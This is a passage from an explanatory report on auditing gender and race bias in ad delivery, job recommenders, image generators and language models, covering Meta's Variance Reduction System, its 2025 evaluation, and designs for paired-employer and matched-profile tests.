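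The correction adjusts the bid without changing the relevance model's prediction. In the earlier example, the model predicted a 1% chance that the woman would click, so the job ad's $2 bid was worth 2 cents in her auction and lost to a rival worth 3 cents. If the VRS multiplies the bid by 1.6, the ad is worth 3.2 cents and she sees it, with the prediction still at 1%.

### Which ads it covers, and whether it still applies

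Meta promised in *Expanding Our Work on Ads Fairness* (2022) to address age, gender and estimated race, but the compliance targets cover only gender and estimated race. *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (Austin, 2023) dates the US launch to January 2023 for housing ads and October 2023 for employment and credit ads, which Meta added voluntarily. It does not list education ads.

The targets also allow a sizable delivery skew. For housing ads with at least 1,000 impressions, Meta had to keep the variance at or below 10% for 91.7% of ads by gender and 81% by estimated race. Two paired ads with the same targeting have the same eligible ratio, so if one is 10 points above that ratio and the other is 10 points below, both comply even though the delivery skew between them is 20 points. The neutral college ads differed by 7 points at most, so such a pair could meet the target with no correction.

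Meta's legal duty has probably ended. The Justice Department announced in 2023 that court oversight would last through June 27, 2026, and no extension appears to have followed. Meta does not seem to have announced that it has withdrawn the VRS. Meta's *Special Ad Categories*, updated in May 2026, still requires advertisers to label ads for housing, employment, and financial products and services, and its *2026 Out-Of-Cycle Changes* (2026) lists no change to those categories up to November 5. The continued labeling requirement is weak evidence that the VRS is still running, because the labels also trigger limits on targeting and would be needed without it.

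An auditor can check directly by running one ad with a housing label and one without, as outside researchers did in 2025.

### The 2025 outside evaluation

Imana and colleagues bought pairs of identical ads and labeled only one of each pair as housing, which turned on the VRS. They couldn't use real housing ads, because Meta requires a label on those. They chose six other ads, most of which they had reason to expect would skew:

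- a hair product, which they expected to reach more Black women
- golf, which they expected to reach more white men
- Arizona State and Colorado State, two of the public colleges from their earlier audit
- insurance and a financial product, which Meta planned to bring under the VRS in 2025

Each ad ran for 24 hours on a $20 budget and received about 1,500 impressions. Six ads, two characteristics (race and gender) and three audiences made 36 paired runs. The two copies in each pair went to different random samples of North Carolina voters so that they wouldn't bid against each other.

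The VRS reduced variance by race from above 10% to below 10% in all 18 runs, and to below 5% in 15 of them. The gender runs were a much weaker test because variance was already below 5% in 15 of 18 without the VRS.

The researchers couldn't see Meta's eligible ratio, so they estimated it from the average audience of the ads with the VRS on, which was 42% Black. This is slightly circular, since ads that cluster together will always be close to their own average. But in a separate check, about 43% of the people on the lists whom Meta could match to an account were Black.

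The correction depended heavily on the label. The researchers ran the hair-product ad on three audiences with each kind of label:

| Label | Black share of the ad's audience |
|---|---|
| None | 60–65% |
| Employment or credit | 55–60% |
| Housing | 43–44% |

If we take the middle of each range and use 42% as the target, the housing label removed over nine-tenths of the excess, while the other labels removed about a quarter. Meta has not published targets for employment and credit, and it had no legal duty to match its housing targets there. This result comes from only one ad, which was not a job ad, but it suggests that someone who repeated the Domino's and Instacart test in 2025 would have been testing a system with a fairly weak correction.

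The label may also change more than the bids, because Meta's models leave out self-reported protected characteristics for all three labeled categories. Different inputs could explain some of the difference between a labeled and an unlabeled ad, but they could not easily explain the difference between the housing and employment labels.

Ads with the VRS on reached 9.8% fewer people on average, and the cost of reaching 1,000 people rose by 12%. In four of six runs of the hair-product ad, both groups saw less of it. Critics call this "leveling down", because the shares become more equal without anyone gaining. An auditor should report how many people in each group an ad reached, as well as the shares. If the Domino's ad went from reaching 1,200 men and 800 women to reaching 800 of each, the skew would disappear without any more women seeing the job.

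### What a clean result shows after a correction

Suppose an auditor reruns a pair that used to produce a delivery skew of 8 points and now finds none. If the platform has retrained its relevance model, the model may no longer link the employer with men. If the platform has only added a correction to the bids, the model may still score men and women exactly as before. Timmaraju and colleagues class the VRS as a post-processing method, which adjusts a system's results rather than the predictions inside it.

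The distinction may not matter to a job seeker, who sees the ad either way, but it matters to an auditor who wants to know what the model has learned. The old association would reappear if the platform turned off the correction, or in any kind of ad the correction doesn't cover. The same relevance model might also influence which job posts or pages the platform recommends, where no one is adjusting bids.

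However, the VRS's adjustments could eventually change the model. If the model underestimates women's interest in an ad, showing the ad to more women would supply the data needed to correct the estimate. The added data would not remove a prediction that women are less likely to click if that prediction is accurate.

An auditor could separate the effect of Meta's delivery model from that of the VRS by running two copies of the Strayer and Colorado State ad pair at the same time, one unlabeled and one labeled as housing. The unlabeled pair would show how the ads are delivered without the VRS, and comparing it with the labeled pair would show how much of the skew the VRS removes. This is much better than comparing a new result with one from 2023, because the schools' marketing, their enrollment and Meta's models may all have changed since then. Meta warns that it may pause ads with the wrong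 label, though Imana and colleagues knew of no case of it rejecting a non-housing ad labeled as housing.

Job ads are harder to test because employers must give them the employment label. An auditor could use only the earliest impressions, which should mostly reflect the uncorrected system, since Imana and colleagues saw the VRS begin to take effect only after a few hours of delivery. The auditor would have to combine many pairs of ads to get enough of these impressions. Raising the budget might not help, because the VRS updates after a certain number of impressions and faster spending would trigger those updates sooner.

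Changes to a platform's tools can also disrupt a retest. In June 2026 Meta replaced the media markets in its reports with Comscore Markets. An auditor who infers race from location now has to redraw the voter lists to fit the new boundaries. Auditors can still use the lists for job ads because Meta dropped a plan to bar some uploaded lists from housing, employment and financial campaigns, according to Meta's *Version 22.0*.

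### When the platform knows the test

The pairings of Domino's with Instacart and Strayer with Colorado State are now published tests. A platform that wanted to look better could give those names special treatment. Engineers acting in good faith might also use the published pairs to check their fixes, and stop once those pairs no longer showed a disparity. Either way, the pairs would stop representing the thousands of employers and colleges that no one had tested. There is no evidence that Meta has done either.

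The best protection is to keep some pairs secret until the ads have run. An auditor could choose six equivalent pairs by the same rules, three old and three new, and run them in the same week. If the new pairs still show skew and the old ones don't, the platform has probably corrected delivery only for the pairs it knew about. With about 1,900 recipients per ad, this comparison would reliably detect a difference of about 3.3 points between the average skews of the two sets. Pairs also vary for other reasons, so a difference of that size would justify testing more new pairs before accusing the platform.

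A platform could also treat small ads better than large ones. Under the settlement, an ad with 1,000 impressions counts the same as one with a million, and 19% of the larger housing ads may exceed the 10% limit for race. Using data on about 33,000 political ads, Imana and colleagues estimated that if Meta left out the largest 19%, it would leave out 79% of all impressions. The settlement allows this, but they don't show that Meta does it. Audit ads that cost $20 or $50 are small, so at least one pair in any retest should have a budget closer to a real campaign's.

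The official reviewer, the consulting firm Guidehouse, could not have caught either problem because it recalculated the variances from totals that Meta supplied and bought no ads of its own. Meta had proposed the firm and paid it to verify compliance, with the Justice Department's consent.

### Splitting the budget instead

Imana and colleagues also tried a simpler correction. They divided a $20 budget into four $5 campaigns, aimed separately at Black men, Black women, white men and white women, and compared the results with those of a single $20 campaign under the VRS. Across 36 comparisons, splitting the budget generally reached more people in every group. The higher cost of the VRS therefore results from how Meta built it and is not an unavoidable cost of reaching a more balanced audience.

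Employers can't use this method on their own because Meta doesn't let advertisers choose a gender for job, housing or financial ads. Meta could do it for them, using the estimates of race and gender it already uses for its Variance Reduction System (VRS). Even with equal budgets, the ads may reach fewer people in one group because that group costs more to reach.

That happened in the Google Search campaign that Corpus and Koenecke studied with a US state agency. The agency was advertising a website for people starting businesses. Women owned only 39% of US businesses in 2023 and were also underrepresented among owners in the state, so the agency wanted to be sure its ads didn't widen the gap. This was not a paired test, because the agency had no second institution to compare with.

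The agency ran the same ads in two campaigns for 31 weeks in 2024. It asked Google to maximize clicks in the first and "conversions", meaning further clicks on useful parts of the website, in the second. Among users whose gender Google had inferred, men received 55.0% of the impressions in the first campaign and 48.6% in the second. The disparity in business ownership was the same for both, so it can't by itself explain why only the first skewed toward men. Men clicked more often in the first campaign, which may be why Google favored them there, but Corpus and Koenecke could not isolate the cause.

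They then split the budget equally by gender for six weeks in early 2025. Google has a third label, "unknown", for users whose gender it can't infer. These users may be more likely to be poor or non-binary, so leaving them out would be a bad result for a public service. Google doesn't let advertisers target them separately, so Corpus and Koenecke ran one campaign for women and one for men, and alternated which of the two also included unknown users.

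| Who each campaign targeted | Men's share, click goal | Men's share, conversion goal |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone (original) | 55.0% | 48.6% |
| One gender plus unknown users | 54.7% | 49.4% |
| One gender only | 52.2% | 52.6% |

The shares exclude users of unknown gender. Corpus and Koenecke describe the version with these users as a middle ground that reduces skew at less cost than targeting one gender alone. The evidence for the lower cost is clearer than the evidence for reduced skew. With the click goal, men's share fell by 0.3 percentage points, and the 99% confidence interval for that share ran from 53.3% to 56.1%, so there may have been no change. The original and split campaigns also ran at different times of year.

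Targeting one gender at a time did more to balance the click campaign's audience but pushed the conversion campaign past equal numbers of men and women. Women cost more to reach in both campaigns, so equal spending bought more impressions for men. At the click campaign's prices, the agency would have needed to spend about 52% of the money on women to get equal numbers of impressions. Both kinds of split cost more per impression than the original campaign. This doesn't contradict the Meta result, which was a comparison with the VRS, not with an ordinary campaign.

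Users of unknown gender can also change the measured skew. Suppose an ad gets 440 impressions from men, 360 from women and 200 from users of unknown gender. Men's share of the known impressions is 55%, but their true share could be anywhere from 44% to 64%. Corpus and Koenecke simulated several plausible gender mixes for the unknown users, including one that was 58% men. The split campaign still came closer to parity than the original under most of them. The VRS has the same problem, because Meta leaves impressions from users of unknown gender out of its variance calculation. The problem is smaller in a paired test if both ads reach similar numbers of unknown users with a similar mix of genders, though an auditor can check only the numbers.

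## The same disparities as tests of search engines, recommenders and language models

An ad auditor treats it as a warning sign when Facebook shows the Domino's ad to relatively more men, in line with Domino's workforce. Researchers who study search engines, image generators and language models also compare a system's output with figures on who does which job, but they often treat a match as accuracy and count only a departure from the figures as bias.

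### Word associations and image searches

An early comparison used word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers so that words from similar contexts get similar lists. Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2017), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, showed that embeddings learned from ordinary text contain many human biases. Their earlier draft, *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases* (Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan, 2016), explains how they scored an occupation such as "plumber":

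**Score = (average similarity to female words − average similarity to male words) / standard deviation of all these similarities**

The test used eight female words, such as "woman" and "her", and eight male words. The embedding was trained on about 840 billion words of web text. Across 50 occupations, the scores correlated at 0.90 with US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) figures for women's share of workers in 2015. The researchers called this association "veridical", meaning true to the world as it was, and used "prejudice" only for biases that do harm.

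A system's output can correlate perfectly with the real figures and still exaggerate the disparities. This would happen if the system turned every 30% into 10% and every 70% into 90%, and left 50% alone. What produces the correlation is also uncertain. *Word Embeddings Quantify 100 Years of Gender and Ethnic Stereotypes* (2017) found that the associations in embeddings follow people's stereotypes about occupations more closely than they follow the actual shares of women.

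Researchers can measure exaggeration in image searches directly because the results can be expressed as percentages. *Unequal Representation and Gender Stereotypes in Image Search Results for Occupations* (Kay, Matuszek and Munson, 2015) compared Google's top 100 images for each occupation with BLS figures. The researchers started with 96 occupations and paid three people to label the gender of the workers in each image. They kept 45 occupations after dropping those with too many unclear images, such as firefighters in silhouette.

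Mostly male occupations tended to look even more male in the images, although the evidence for exaggeration was weak (p = 0.06). Women were also slightly underrepresented overall. Kay and colleagues estimated that about 45% of the images would show women for an occupation with equal numbers of men and women, although their reported odds ratio of 0.77 gives 43.5%.

Even if the percentages had matched, the images would still have been unfair in some respects. Pictures of the less common gender in an occupation looked less professional on average, and many of the female construction workers were sexualized caricatures.

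The researchers also tested whether search results change what people believe. They asked people to estimate the share of women in an occupation, showed them altered results two weeks later, and asked again. The share of women in the results had a weight of about 7% in the new estimate. Raising that share by 50 percentage points would therefore raise the estimate by about 3.5 points, at least briefly.

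### One occupation, three possible results

Kay and colleagues describe three policies for a search engine, without choosing between them. It could accept or exaggerate stereotypes, match the proportions of men and women in the real workforce, or show equal numbers of each.

Suppose 30% of the workers in an occupation are women, and a system shows 30%, 15% or 50% women. The ad test, in the last row of the table, compares two employers. For that row, assume that 30% is the share of women on one employer's staff, and that women make up 50% of both a comparable employer's staff and the audience its ad reaches.

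| Standard | System shows 30% | System shows 15% | System shows 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Correct | Too few women | Too many women |
| No exaggeration | No bias | Stereotype exaggerated | Stereotype reduced |
| Balance | Too few women | Far too few women | Correct |
| Ad test | Warning: 20-point skew | Warning: 35-point skew | No skew |

The accuracy standard and the ad test give different results for both 30% and 50%. The ad test's result also depends on the second employer. If that employer's audience had also been 30% female, there would have been no delivery skew.

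*The Digital Mirror* (2025) applies the accuracy standard to two image generators, Ideogram and OpenAI's DALL·E 3, using Finnish occupational statistics. It concludes that Ideogram represented both genders fairly because the gender shares in its images fell within the real ranges. In occupations where women hold over 90% of the jobs, 98% of Ideogram's images showed women. In gender-balanced occupations, only 3% of DALL·E 3's images showed women. *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2025) is closer to the exaggeration standard. It labels an occupation "amplified" if the images increase the majority gender's share, and "reduced" if they decrease it.

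Whether a system's output should match the current demographics of an occupation depends on what the output is for. Pictures of nurses describe the occupation, so a match is a reasonable goal, although it can make an existing inequality look natural. A match is a poor goal for job ads, because people who were excluded from the occupation before would hear less about new openings.

*FACT-OR-FAIR* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) separates objective queries, which ask for facts about the world, from subjective ones, in which a model should not apply group statistics to individuals. A chatbot may get both kinds. It should give the real figure if someone asks what share of engineers are women, but it should not leave out engineering because of that figure if a woman asks which jobs to apply for. The paper also proves a trade-off between factuality and fairness as it defines them.

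Accuracy about individuals can also conflict with accuracy about groups. If a system has to guess the gender of an unknown worker in an occupation that is 30% female, its best strategy is to guess "man" every time, which is right 70% of the time but shows no women. A system that randomly guesses "woman" 30% of the time will match the occupation's share of women on average, but will be right only 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²).

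### Too few women in images, too many in stories

Gupta and Brown (2026), in *Newer Is Not Fairer*, made 8,000 images of 20 occupations with four versions of Stable Diffusion, an open image generator. The share of women in the images averaged 20 to 31 percentage points below the BLS figure, depending on the version. The newest version came closest, but the third was worse than the first two.

According to the BLS, 48% of scientists are women, but women made up only between 1% and 18% of the scientists in the images. Gupta and Brown note that the BLS category includes both physicists, about 20% of whom are women, and psychologists, about 75% of whom are. This makes it unclear which figure the images should match, but they showed too few women even if "scientist" means physicist.

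Language models can instead overrepresent women. *More Women, Same Stereotypes* (Chen, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) asked ten models for the opening of a story about a worker, 75 times for each of 106 occupations. Women made up at least 80% of the main characters in 35 occupations, while men did in only five. The average share of men was 14 to 29 percentage points below the BLS figures.

The order of the occupations remained fairly stereotypical. Roughly speaking, in 77% of pairs of occupations, the one with the larger share of women in GPT-4o's stories also had the larger share in the BLS figures. For all ten models, the order was even closer to people's ratings of how masculine or feminine each job seems. That comparison slightly favors the ratings, because the BLS sometimes combines job titles that were rated separately.

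A stable order matters for the ad test because raising women's share of the audience by the same amount for two employers doesn't close the gap between them. If a system raised the share from 30% to 60% for one employer and from 50% to 80% for the other, the delivery skew would still be 20 points.

Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, investigated when in training the extra women appear. They used OLMo 3, a language model whose developer publishes a copy after each stage of training, and asked each copy for stories about workers in 15 occupations. Compared with the copy from before the model trained on example answers, the odds of a female character were 2.3 times as high after that training and 3.1 times as high after the last stage. An odds ratio of 3.1 would raise a 50% share of women to about 76%. The confidence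 intervals for the stages overlap, so the overall rise is more certain than a further rise at each stage.

The example answers contained only 7.7% more female words than male ones and associated most of the 15 occupations with men. Someone who counted those associations would probably have predicted more male characters.

van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Generating the Modal Worker*, found errors in both directions. They had four models write over 1.5 million profiles of workers in 41 occupations. In a typical occupation, DeepSeek V3.1 and Mistral-medium gave every worker the same gender, much like a system that always makes the likeliest guess. But the models often chose the wrong majority. In 27 of the 164 combinations of model and occupation, most of the profiles were of the gender that is the minority in reality, and 20 of those 27 errors favored women. For example, women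 are 20% of software developers, but 85% of Gemini 2.5's software developers were women.

A single summary figure can be misleading. Women were modestly overrepresented on average across occupations, but a regression that pooled the four models estimated that they were underrepresented by 6.1 percentage points in the median occupation. An auditor should therefore also report the result for each occupation.

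The same profiles included salaries. According to the BLS, men in these occupations earn more than women, with a median gap of $7,592. For three of the four models, the median gap was zero. The zero gap is an error by the accuracy standard, but it would benefit a woman who asked one of these models what salary to request.

### Changing the person and keeping the job

Auditors can also test salary advice and job recommendations without labor statistics, by comparing the results for people who differ only in a trait such as gender. For *Measuring Bias in Job Recommender Systems*, Zhang and Kuhn (2024) created 2,240 fictitious profiles on China's four largest job boards, in pairs that were identical except for gender and a name to match. Every two weeks, they recorded the jobs recommended to each profile and had it apply to the top ten.

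Of every 100 jobs that a board recommended to one profile, 12.4 were not recommended to the other. The jobs recommended only to men paid 1.54% more than those recommended only to women and asked for slightly more experience. The wording differed much more, with ads recommended only to women containing 0.58 standard deviations more stereotypically female language, such as "patient" and "careful". Across the whole list, the pay gap was only about 0.2%, because most of the recommended jobs were the same.

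About 7% of the recommendations already differed when the profiles were new and unused. Chance could explain some of this, since two identical male profiles might also get slightly different lists, but it would not consistently give one gender certain kinds of jobs, so the boards must have used gender as an input. The boards also have no auction in which shops can outbid employers for women's attention, as may have happened with Lambrecht and Tucker's STEM ad.

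Testing with profiles that differ only in declared gender can show whether a system treats a man and a woman with the same qualifications differently. The ad test can't show this for any individual, because the men and women who receive the ads differ in many ways. But matched profiles can miss disparities that the ad test detects. If a system ignores declared gender but uses browsing behavior that correlates with it, two profiles with the same behavior will get the same jobs, while real men and women may not.

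A test that changes only the person also doesn't show whether a system reproduces a particular employer's past disparity. Suppose a job board recommends delivery jobs at both Domino's and Instacart to 40% of male profiles and 30% of female ones. Changing the person would show a 10-point gap for each job, but comparing the two employers would show no difference between them, because the gap is the same for both.

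### Adapting the ad test to a job board or chatbot

An auditor can combine the two designs by showing both male and female profiles to the system and recording how often it recommends each of two matched employers. The measure is

**D = (women's rate − men's rate, Instacart) − (women's rate − men's rate, Domino's)**

If the system recommends Instacart to 50% of women and 40% of men, and Domino's to 35% of women and 45% of men, D is 10 − (−10), or 20 percentage points. A positive D is in the same direction as the gender difference between the two workforces. With rates near 50%, reliably detecting a D of 10 points takes about 780 independent results for each combination of gender and employer, or roughly 3,100 in total. Collecting that many results is easy with a chatbot but harder on a job board. Zhang and Kuhn's whole experiment used fewer profiles than that, and the boards froze some of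 their accounts.

The employers need to form an equivalent pair, as in the ad test. The jobs are easier to keep alike with a chatbot, because the auditor can write one description and change only the employer's name. An invented employer is also a simple control, since no job seeker will see the vacancy. The auditor can also ask the chatbot to estimate the share of women at each company. If the estimates match, a skew is less likely to come from what the model learned about the two workforces, though it could have learned an association that doesn't show up in its estimates.

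On a job board, both employers need open vacancies, and a list of 20 recommendations may include neither. The auditor may have to use several employers from each group and count how many of each appear in the list.

The user profiles should differ only in the trait under test, because other differences can affect the result. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) asked five language models to estimate salaries for male and female versions of 2,484 résumés. Each model acted as a regular recruiter and as a senior hiring expert, and in all ten combinations the average estimate was 1% to 3% higher for men. But the versions also differed in wording, such as "technical lead" for a man and "people manager" for a woman. When the wording was the same, a male name, title and pronouns raised the estimate significantly in three of four models acting as the recruiter,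 but in only one of four acting as the expert.

Names alone can still affect the output of recent models. *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles* (2026) changed only the name and found that every model it tested, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, recommended higher salaries for men. The average gap ranged from $1,594 to $15,915.

With profiles that have no history, an auditor can test only the effect of declared gender and names. To test whether a job board also sorts people by their behavior, the auditor could use browsing histories that real men and women had agreed to share. The profiles would then differ in more than gender and name, but comparing two matched employers would cancel out much of that difference, as it does for ads.

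The auditor also has to choose an outcome to count before running the test. *Who Gets the Callback?* (2025) recorded whether a model recommended a man or a woman for each of many real job postings. Without controls for the type of job, the postings for which Google's Gemma chose women paid about 20% less than those for which it chose men. For a chatbot that advises job seekers, the outcome could be which of the two employers it ranks higher.

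An audit's conclusion can depend on which outcome it measures. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency, found that women were 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, which is close to equal. But the agency's system matched women to vacancies whose minimum salary was on average €1,147 lower than men's, a gap that counting only hires would have missed. These were real candidates, so differences in their experience could explain some of the gap.

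A chatbot may also answer the same question differently each time. Asking about one résumé 780 times would measure that variation precisely but reveal little about other applicants, so the auditor should use many résumés. Submitting some pairs of profiles that are identical, including in gender, would show how often the recommendations differ by chance.
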